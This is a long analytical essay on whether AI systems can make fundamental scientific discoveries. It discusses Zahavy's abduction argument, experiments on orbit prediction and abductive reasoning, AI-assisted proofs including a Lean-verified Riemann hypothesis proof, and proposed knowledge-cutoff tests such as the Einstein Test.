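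*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics, so this one result both solved a stated problem and recombined known concepts. The dispute is now about whether AI systems can produce new concepts and questions.

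### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argued that current language models could not have invented general relativity from the knowledge available to Einstein. His argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction goes from the rule that rain wets the street and the fact that it rained to the conclusion that the street is wet. Induction goes from many rainy days and wet streets to the rule. Abduction goes from a wet street to an explanation, such as rain. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion; in the abduction example, a burst pipe could also have wet the street.

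The argument has four premises:

1. General relativity started from new axioms, which deduction couldn't supply because it needs axioms to start from.
2. Induction couldn't supply them either, because Newton's theory made almost no errors for a learner to reduce.
3. Einstein found them by abduction, which he carried out by simulating a physical experience in his mind.
4. Language models do induction and deduction but can't make this kind of abduction, because they handle the symbols of physics without any experience of what the symbols stand for.

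In 1907, Einstein imagined the experience described in the third premise. A person who lets go of an object while falling from a roof sees it stay alongside, as if there were no gravity. A person in a sealed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, an idea now called the equivalence principle.

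Zahavy leaves the choice of principles to the human but gives language models a large share of the work. He thinks a model might have noticed the clash between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the field theory of electromagnetism. Given Einstein's principles, it could plausibly have derived the final equations, and it might have avoided a mistake Einstein made on the way. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Finding the correct equations took two more years. Zahavy later added that he had been studying this one discovery, and that simply scaling up current systems might prove him wrong.

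### Was there nothing in the data?

The second premise is right about prediction errors. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. They didn't measure starlight bending near the Sun until years after general relativity was published. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little to gain from rethinking space and time.

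But data can contain a clue without containing an error. Newton's theory uses mass in two ways. Inertial mass m_i measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

m_i a = m_g g, so a = (m_g / m_i) g.

All bodies fall at the same rate only if their inertial and gravitational masses are always in the same proportion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be, but experiments had confirmed that they are to about one part in a billion. Einstein called the law that all bodies fall at the same rate "uncommonly peculiar" and said that his thought about the falling observer gave it a deep meaning. Abduction starts from a surprising fact, and a language model could have read about this one.

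A learner trained only to predict would still have ignored the clue, because Newton's theory gives the right answers once m_i = m_g is added as an assumption. To use the clue, it would have had to look for unexplained coincidences or for contradictions between theories. Developers can set a model to do that. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that revises its provisional axioms in response to theoretical contradictions, much as training adjusts a model in response to prediction loss. The second premise therefore rules out finding general relativity by fitting observations, but not by other kinds of search.

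General relativity is also an extreme case. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) separates theory building, in which physicists start from principles and calculate whether they reproduce known results, from theory discovery, in which they work back from large datasets to theories that could explain them. Einstein's work on gravity was theory building. Quantum theory began with a formula that Max Planck fitted to measurements of the radiation from hot bodies, before anyone had the principles to explain it. An argument based on one discovery can't show that every major discovery needs the same step.

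### Can language models form hypotheses?

The fourth premise rests on a confusion between how a model learns and what it can do afterwards. Pretraining finds patterns in text, but the finished model can suggest a burst pipe or a street cleaner when asked why a street is wet on a dry day. It can then rule out the pipe when told that the water mains are intact. Proposing explanations and keeping the ones that pass a check is already abduction as Peirce described it.

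Zahavy's own example supports this. He says an abductive leap is needed to solve ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. AI systems have solved many of these puzzles. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, and denies only that they can invent a cause that language has no template for yet.

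Language models are not fully reliable even at ordinary abduction. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven models 600 tasks about worlds of 9 to 12 objects. Each task had a general rule that some objects seemed to break, and the model had to write a logical formula defining the exceptions. A program then checked whether the formula removed every contradiction. It also counted the exceptions, because a model could usually remove the contradictions by calling every object an exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro's formulas worked in 98.0% of cases on the worlds it had seen, but in only 69.7% on new ones.

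The model could nearly always explain what it was shown, but its explanation often failed on new worlds. This weakness doesn't look permanent, because the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored only 50.0% on new worlds. The tasks also supplied all the basic concepts, so they don't test whether a model could invent one.

### Does the step require a body?

Physical experience can't be enough to discover the equivalence principle, because everyone has physical experience and almost nobody thought of the principle. It may not be necessary either. By Newton's equations, a falling observer and an object they drop both accelerate at g, so their relative acceleration is zero and the object stays at rest relative to the observer. A model can derive this without ever having fallen, but it can't derive the decision to treat the result as a basic truth about gravity instead of a coincidence.

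Perhaps the feeling of falling helped Einstein take the idea seriously. He said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but this describes how one person thought and doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same idea.

Some of Zahavy's other examples involve conviction more than sensation, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be central. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, adds Michael Faraday, whose belief that nature was the orderly work of God led him to expect unity among apparently separate forces. Leslie says such convictions work like search heuristics. They help a scientist choose which ideas to keep working on, and it isn't obvious that this requires a body.

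Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that simulates an environment in which an agent can act. He mentions DeepMind's Genie, which responds to an agent's actions, whereas a video generator only shows what usually comes next. A simulation would let an agent cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. But a simulator built from the physics of 1907 would follow Newton's laws, so it would show the agent only what those laws already imply. Even if simulation is necessary, current methods may still be enough, because developers already train models on video and agents can write and run physics simulations.

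### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Kepler found geometric rules that predict where planets will be, and Newton found a law of force that explained those rules and applied far beyond planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

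The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had built its predictions on this law, a little extra training should have been enough. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, its force predictions were poor.

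In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a short formula to fit five samples of the network's force predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they did the same with a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

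The test is harder than it looks because in most of these simulations a planet's mass had no effect on its path, so the network couldn't learn the mass from the paths. To address this, the team gave the network two true force values from each test system, enough to determine the unknown constant. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but that network did no better. The five formulas may still make the network look more disordered than it was, because a program that fits formulas to poor predictions can fit different noise each time.

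Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well with a poor grasp of what produces the data. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained them to draw the board, they often drew it wrong, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board, which was all that predicting the next move had required. Learning to predict moves had still taught the networks a lot about the board. After further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same network without that earlier training.

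A single law matters because it applies where there are no data. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Miles Cranmer points out that machine-learning models tend to do badly on cases unlike their training data, whereas the mathematics of general relativity led to black holes, which nobody had conceived of in 1915.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a general law, but not that AI can't find one. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravity from orbits. They also gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions with a few force values and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But the models had already learned Newton's law, and the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the task tested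 whether they could recognise a known law rather than discover a new one.

### Away from theory

Shalyt and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI's contributions to physics as a whole. Human astronomy began with tables that predicted eclipses, moved on to formulas such as Kepler's, and then to general principles. AI has moved in the opposite direction, from early programs such as BACON, which searched data for explicit equations, to more recent successes such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, which predict very accurately without giving a theory.

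They sort discoveries into three types: new solutions or predictions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they could name AI contributions of the first two types but none of the third. They attribute the trend to what researchers choose to build rather than to any law of AI, and say that growing evidence suggests there is no fundamental limit on AI creativity.

The empty category is weak evidence of a ceiling, because people rarely make discoveries of this kind either. Suppose physicists make one such discovery every ten years on average. An AI system as productive as all of them together would still have a 74% chance of making none in its first three years. Some of the difficulty may also come from physics itself. According to *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026), the need to build and run large experiments limits progress more than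 any shortage of new ideas.

### Which ideas deserve the effort?

If experiments are the scarce resource, choosing what to test is the most important skill. Shalyt's team write that novelty is easy to find in a large enough search space, and that it is harder to judge how much an idea might yield for the effort. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 hypotheses, one of which is right, and then filters out all but 1% of the wrong ones. A laboratory that can test five a year would need about 20 years to test the 100 or so that remain. If the model let through only 0.1% of the wrong ones, the laboratory would need about two years.

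The team suspect that models lack this judgement because scientists rarely write down how they exercise it, which leaves little to imitate. The experiment by Wu and colleagues seems to be evidence that models do have it, since GPT-5.4 usually picked the successful approach out of four, though its own proposals did not much resemble that approach. But choosing among four serious candidates is much easier than choosing among thousands.

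Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames how models are trained. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same kind of student. They test models on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had been taught. He therefore expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses.

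This can't be entirely right, because pretraining text includes heretics and cranks, and a model will argue that everyone is wrong if asked. Shalyt's team make the complaint more precise by arguing that training pushes models towards a field's consensus, so they give up an odd idea when the field disagrees, whereas Einstein worked on relativity for a decade. But most people who spend ten years on an idea their field rejects are wrong. Stubbornness helps only someone who has chosen the right idea, so Wolf's complaint is also about judgement.

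One of Wolf's observations is out of date. He wrote in 2025 that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a good counterexample.

### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

Days after the news about the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative because no AI has come up with a *question* of that quality. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts.

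The charge that critics have changed the test is fair only against those who once treated a great proof as sufficient and changed their minds when AI produced one. Wolf, by contrast, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', and said that this would not count as a paradigm shift. He asked instead for new questions, or for connections between fields that open up a new area of research. Zahavy also conceded in January 2026 that models were rapidly mastering proof.

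Leslie criticises sceptics for redefining "reasoning" after each success, and enthusiasts for answering every failure with "not yet", which no evidence could refute.

Häggström's other objection is stronger. A mathematical question becomes famous through a social process that takes years. Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and David Hilbert put it on his list of great unsolved problems in 1900. The best models have been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year, so even if an AI has already posed a great question, we would not expect to know of it yet.

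Mathematicians can judge sooner whether an idea is worth building on. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. The construction was obscure at first, but within the month people had worked out the geometry behind it and extended it to an infinite family. People asked the follow-up questions, but a model's question could be judged the same way, by what others manage to do with it.

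## What AI systems have achieved in research and engineering

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. People had posed nearly all of these problems, but how much they contributed to the solutions varied widely. In some cases a model produced a proof from one prompt, and in others a mathematician chose the approach and worked with the model for weeks.

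| Result in 2026 | Source of the question | Source of the method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (May) | Mathematicians | The model | Outside mathematicians |
| Ten long-standing problems (August) | Mathematicians | The model | Lean |
| A new result on the zeta function (August) | A by-product of another request | The model, extending human work | Two mathematicians and Lean |
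| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Mathematicians | Disputed | Lean |
| 372 open problems (October) | Mathematicians | The model, mostly from one prompt | Lean for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Mathematicians | A mathematician and the model | Lean and several independent checkers |

### Proofs from a single prompt

The Erdős conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has almost 2n. Some rescaled grids do slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest possible count grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. In May an OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements whose counts exceed n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

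According to OpenAI, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics or built to search proof strategies. The company had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician impressed by the result, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

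One success from a collection of unknown size doesn't show how often the model succeeds. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared in August and covered fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. OpenAI said the tokens cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

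A fixed list of problems gives a better measure. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model got six or seven out of ten research-level problems right in the second round of the First Proof test.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model, a success rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems it received. Ninety of the solved problems were on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues judged at least three to be at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so a lucky search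 for a single odd case can't account for most of them.

People contributed little to these results beyond the problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in research at this level.

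The model might solve more than 9.3% of the problems if given more attempts, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a ceiling. If the model made one attempt at each problem, the figure could come from a model that always solves 9.3% of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that has a 9.3% chance on every problem. With fifty attempts at each problem, the first model would still solve 9.3% of them, while the second would solve about 99%. The real model is presumably somewhere in between, but one attempt per problem isn't enough to tell where. The rate also probably depends heavily on which problems are chosen, since OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement.

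In one of the October results, the model found a way to compute the Fourier transform in fewer steps than the standard method. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies and is used throughout engineering. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes the new method's running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, this would save less than one step in a trillion, even if the new method had no other overhead. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of papers could do new things with them, some of them practical.

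### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. A famous problem about them is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September OpenAI announced a solution and wrote the full result in Lean.

Mathematicians were close behind OpenAI, or perhaps level with it. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about the progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, traces their work to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-checked proofs of three results. They were holding back a fourth, on a version of the equations with weaker friction, until Lean finished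 checking it.

The two announcements set off a heated dispute about how much of the credit belonged to people (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The proof is clear evidence that AI can finish work this difficult, but weaker evidence that it can find the approach without help, because people had already found a promising one.

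### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis implies that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this predicts by at most about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Up to a million, the probabilities add up to about 78,627 and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below √1,000,000 = 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. He proposed that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

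By August, Anthropic had asked its model Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it, but found a different new result, volunteered to write a paper about it, and recommended that a number theorist check the work. By October, AI had also proved that the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are within 3/8 of the 1/2 Riemann conjectured, and so can't exceed 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis.

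Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his statement, which contains a timeline of the main advances. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced something called the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November.

The new argument derives from a proof by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. His method relies on functions with repeated zeros at the same point, which differentiation can detect. The method had not carried over to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

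By Alpöge's account, he proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a toy version of the problem, and he identified the real setting that resembled the toy version. The ideas led to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift converts one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each lift could imitate one repeat. Claude then proposed that for a sum over the first X numbers, the chain should be √X lifts long, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge thinks this suggestion will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and says there were tens of such moments. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

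In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) concludes from this history that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the whole process. The failed attempt by August fits his view, but it wasn't a fair test, because OpenAI's October idea did not exist yet and the models may have improved since. The October release is the relevant evidence for claims about the limits of AI working without human help, while the Riemann proof shows what current methods can do with one expert's help.

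The proof answers a suspicion about the earlier results, that AI might be solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus estimated that a proof would come in 2035, and in July their estimate had been in the 2040s.

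### How to check 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks, which match questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
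2. The code has to compile without errors.
3. It has to prove that exact statement, and not something else under the same name. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages went through the exported proof.

The fourth check needs more than one program because Lean's own core has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as Aaronson notes. Formal proofs that assume set theory show that two of the checkers never accept an invalid argument. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these two accepted the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. He ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts came from ordinary software.

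A human attempt at the same problem shows how much this kind of checking matters. A 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. By late November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that had one.

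The Riemann library is also a remarkable piece of engineering. It has 175,187 modules and probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. Mathlib, which took hundreds or perhaps thousands of people several years, has a little over two million lines. Suppose that a system wrote 17.4 million lines with a one-in-a-million chance of an error in each and no way to correct any of them. The chance of a flawless result would be

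(1 − 0.000001)^17,400,000 ≈ 1 in 36 million.

Lean rejects invalid steps, so a system can correct them and carry on. The length of the work therefore matters much less than it does in LeCun's argument that errors add up.

### A proof that nobody understands

No person has read the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it once at five minutes a page would take about ten years of full-time work. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

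Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede therefore call the proof an empty triumph. For most of history, they argue, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass those ideas on. Readers who followed the proof could then believe the theorem without having to trust anyone. A formal proof can guarantee that a theorem is true without giving anyone this understanding. They think a genuine proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight.

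Their point about trust is only partly right in this case. Anyone with a fast enough computer and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check in minutes without having to trust Alpöge. They still have to rely on a program, though, whereas a reader of an ordinary proof relies on understanding it.

The point about insight is much stronger, but it applies more to the Riemann proof than to AI proofs in general. Mathematicians explained the Erdős disproof in a companion paper, and worked out the geometry behind Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within a month. Alpöge himself expects drastic simplifications of the Riemann proof. Aaronson thinks people will probably need years to extract and rebuild its ideas.

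In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asks the profession to put less emphasis on rewarding the first proof of a result and more on rewarding people who explain and referee proofs, or who find the right proof after the first one. If AI systems are good at this work too, much of De Toffoli and Duede's objection would no longer apply. It would still be a fair objection to a system that could produce only unreadable proofs, because a new field of science develops from concepts that other researchers can use.

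### Where the new ideas came from

Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that he had not heard of anyone reporting a new technique or concept in the Riemann proof. Alpöge's statement, which Marcus had read, does describe new ideas. It calls one of the two ideas in the toy problem "new and shocking" and presents the chain of theta lifts as a surprise to specialists. But Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Theta lifts are a standard construction, though using them in a chain whose length grows with the problem seems to be new. That makes the proof an extraordinary recombination of known concepts. Whether it also contains a new concept depends on whether mathematicians find something in it that they want to name and reuse.

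The Erdős disproof also recombines known concepts, but a recombination can still be original. A mathematician quoted in eWeek praised the disproof's "original ingenious ideas".

The history of the Riemann proof also bears on Byrnes's claim that language models are bad at using concepts from outside their training data. Alpöge's timeline starts with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its model's 722 manuscripts, so the idea seems to have come from an AI system. Unless Anthropic retrained Claude within the next few weeks, Claude must have received the idea in a prompt rather than in training, and it still helped develop the idea into something much larger. Byrnes could reply that the idea was built from familiar parts and that Alpöge steered the work. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow his claim to long chains of new concepts that a model has to build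 without guidance.

Alpöge's part was to notice that two ideas might work together and to find the right place to try them. Shalyt and colleagues think models lack this kind of judgement. We can't conclude from this one case that Claude lacked it, because Alpöge made the choice first.

Of the results in this record, Claude's August result comes closest to addressing a question that no person asked. Anthropic calls it an unintended by-product of the original request. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then compared it with earlier work, and Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, wrote a Lean version. The step is modest, because the result extended mathematicians' ideas in a subject whose concepts already existed. But Claude identified something worth reporting other than the answer to its question, which researchers also have to do.

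### Outside mathematics

Marcus argues that the Riemann proof is weak evidence of what AI can do in other fields. Mathlib is specialised for mathematics, and he expects it to be of little use for more open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. He adds that formal verification is difficult outside mathematics. He compares the proof with the victory of the chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he regards as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

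The comparison is incomplete because the newer systems are more general. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose. Mathematicians checked its proof without using Mathlib, a two-million-line library of formalized mathematics. Not every AI discovery in mathematics therefore depends on formal tools, though such tools may well have helped train the models.

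Yudkowsky takes the Riemann proof as a sign that similar methods will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus both expect the fastest progress where reliable tests exist, but they disagree about how much valuable work has such tests. Much of software engineering does, and METR's time horizons show rapid progress there.

AI systems have far fewer recorded achievements where people have to judge the result, and models did worse on METR's tasks of that kind. A correct proof is a complete success even if it is ugly. An experiment also has to answer a question that matters, or it can waste a laboratory's year even if it runs perfectly, and no checker can determine beforehand whether the question matters.

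### Which ceiling claims survive

For checkable work, the record refutes two claims:

- **A system that starts from human text cannot go beyond what people have achieved.** Models have proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove, often from a single prompt. The refutation covers current methods as a whole. It doesn't cover pure imitation, because developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement.
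- **Errors must accumulate until long work fails.** The Riemann proof is long enough to count against any general claim of this kind.

Byrnes's claim about frozen models is now weaker, for the reason given above, but the results in this section don't contradict his main prediction. None of them required a model to build up a large body of new concepts over years without human help.

The record leaves these claims untouched:

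- **Reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model can already do.** A list of solved problems can't settle this without a comparison with the base model.
- **Language models cannot originate a new principle.** Zahavy's example was the equivalence principle, and nothing in the record is comparable. The proofs answer questions that mathematicians had already stated in terms of existing concepts.
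- **Current methods will fail where nobody can supply a reliable check.** The strongest results all come from a field in which experts or programs can establish that an answer is right, so they can't show what happens without one.
- **AI systems cannot run a research programme by themselves.** OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge chose which ideas to pursue. A system that made such choices well for several years would refute the claim, but the most capable models have not existed for that long.

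## How a ceiling could be tested

Several claims about a ceiling remain unrefuted only because existing research doesn't test them. Experiments could test them, but a model's failure in an experiment is easy to misread. In spring 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI systems, analysed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. Both models scored below 1%. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article in The Decoder, traced the low scores to three recurring mistakes. By December a newer model had scored 100%. The early scores measured how two models performed under one set of conditions, so they could not establish what current methods can never do.

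### What would count as evidence

Failures are evidence of a ceiling only if they continue as developers add scale and effort. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, solve 10%, 14% and 15.6% of a set of tasks. The second gain is 60% smaller than the first, and if gains kept shrinking at that rate, no amount of computation would raise the success rate above 16.7%. Rates of 10%, 14% and 18% would suggest slow progress instead of a ceiling, but three results are too few to establish either pattern.

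Performance should also level off for every kind of effort, including more attempts, longer reasoning, better software around the model and different training recipes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as it gets more time to think. That limit applies to one model, and later models have scored far above it.

A test also needs a control, a person or model that succeeds under the same conditions. If people who read the same books can solve the problems, the books were good enough. If an otherwise identical model succeeds without the handicap under study, the handicap explains the failure. Without a control, we can't rule out that the model failed because the test was bad.

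Finally, both sides have to commit to a prediction before the test, as Carlini asks sceptics to do, so that neither can explain the result away. The prediction should give a number and a budget, because a run of failures may be bad luck.

### The knowledge-cutoff test

It is hard to test whether a model can make discoveries, because an answer nobody knows is hard to grade and a known answer was probably in the training data. A knowledge-cutoff model avoids this problem. It is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so it can be tested on later discoveries, whose answers are known but were not in its training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. He suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find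 general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

To test Zahavy's claim, the text given to the model would have to stop before 1907, when Einstein published the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks language models can't take that step, but a complete collection of physics up to 1911 already contains it, both in the 1907 publication and in a 1911 paper where Einstein returned to it. A model that reached the final equations of general relativity from that collection would have done only the part that Zahavy accepts language models can do.

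In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three other researchers proposed a general procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it, but has no other source of knowledge.
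3. The testers direct the system to the unsolved problems of the time, without revealing which facts turned out to matter.
4. The system may ask for experimental data. Experts supply the data if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.
5. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. Judges then check whether the answer is equivalent to the historical theory or better than it.

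Because the committee chooses the breakthrough after seeing the design, developers can't tailor the system to it. Benrimoh and his co-authors don't specify the limits on time and resources or how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also describe a present-day version, in which a system gets all current knowledge and must find something new.

Failure on their test is much harder to interpret than success, though they treat the two as equally clear. If 1,000 physicists were in a position to work on gravity in 1911 and one of them found general relativity, a model exactly as good as a typical member of that group would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it per run. It would fail 100 runs in a row about 90% of the time. A better test would include many discoveries of different sizes. Discoveries that several people made independently, such as natural selection (Darwin and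 Wallace) and the periodic table (Mendeleev and Meyer), would be especially useful because they were evidently within reach of more than one person.

### The first attempts

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test with a model called Machina Mirabilis. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model and raises Hassabis's question, but reports no attempt to answer it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on keeping later text out of its model, TypewriterLM.

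| Model | Training text | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion, read about 2.6 times |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Hla described physical puzzles to his model and asked it to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model failed most of the time, and mainly imitated the phrasing of its old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

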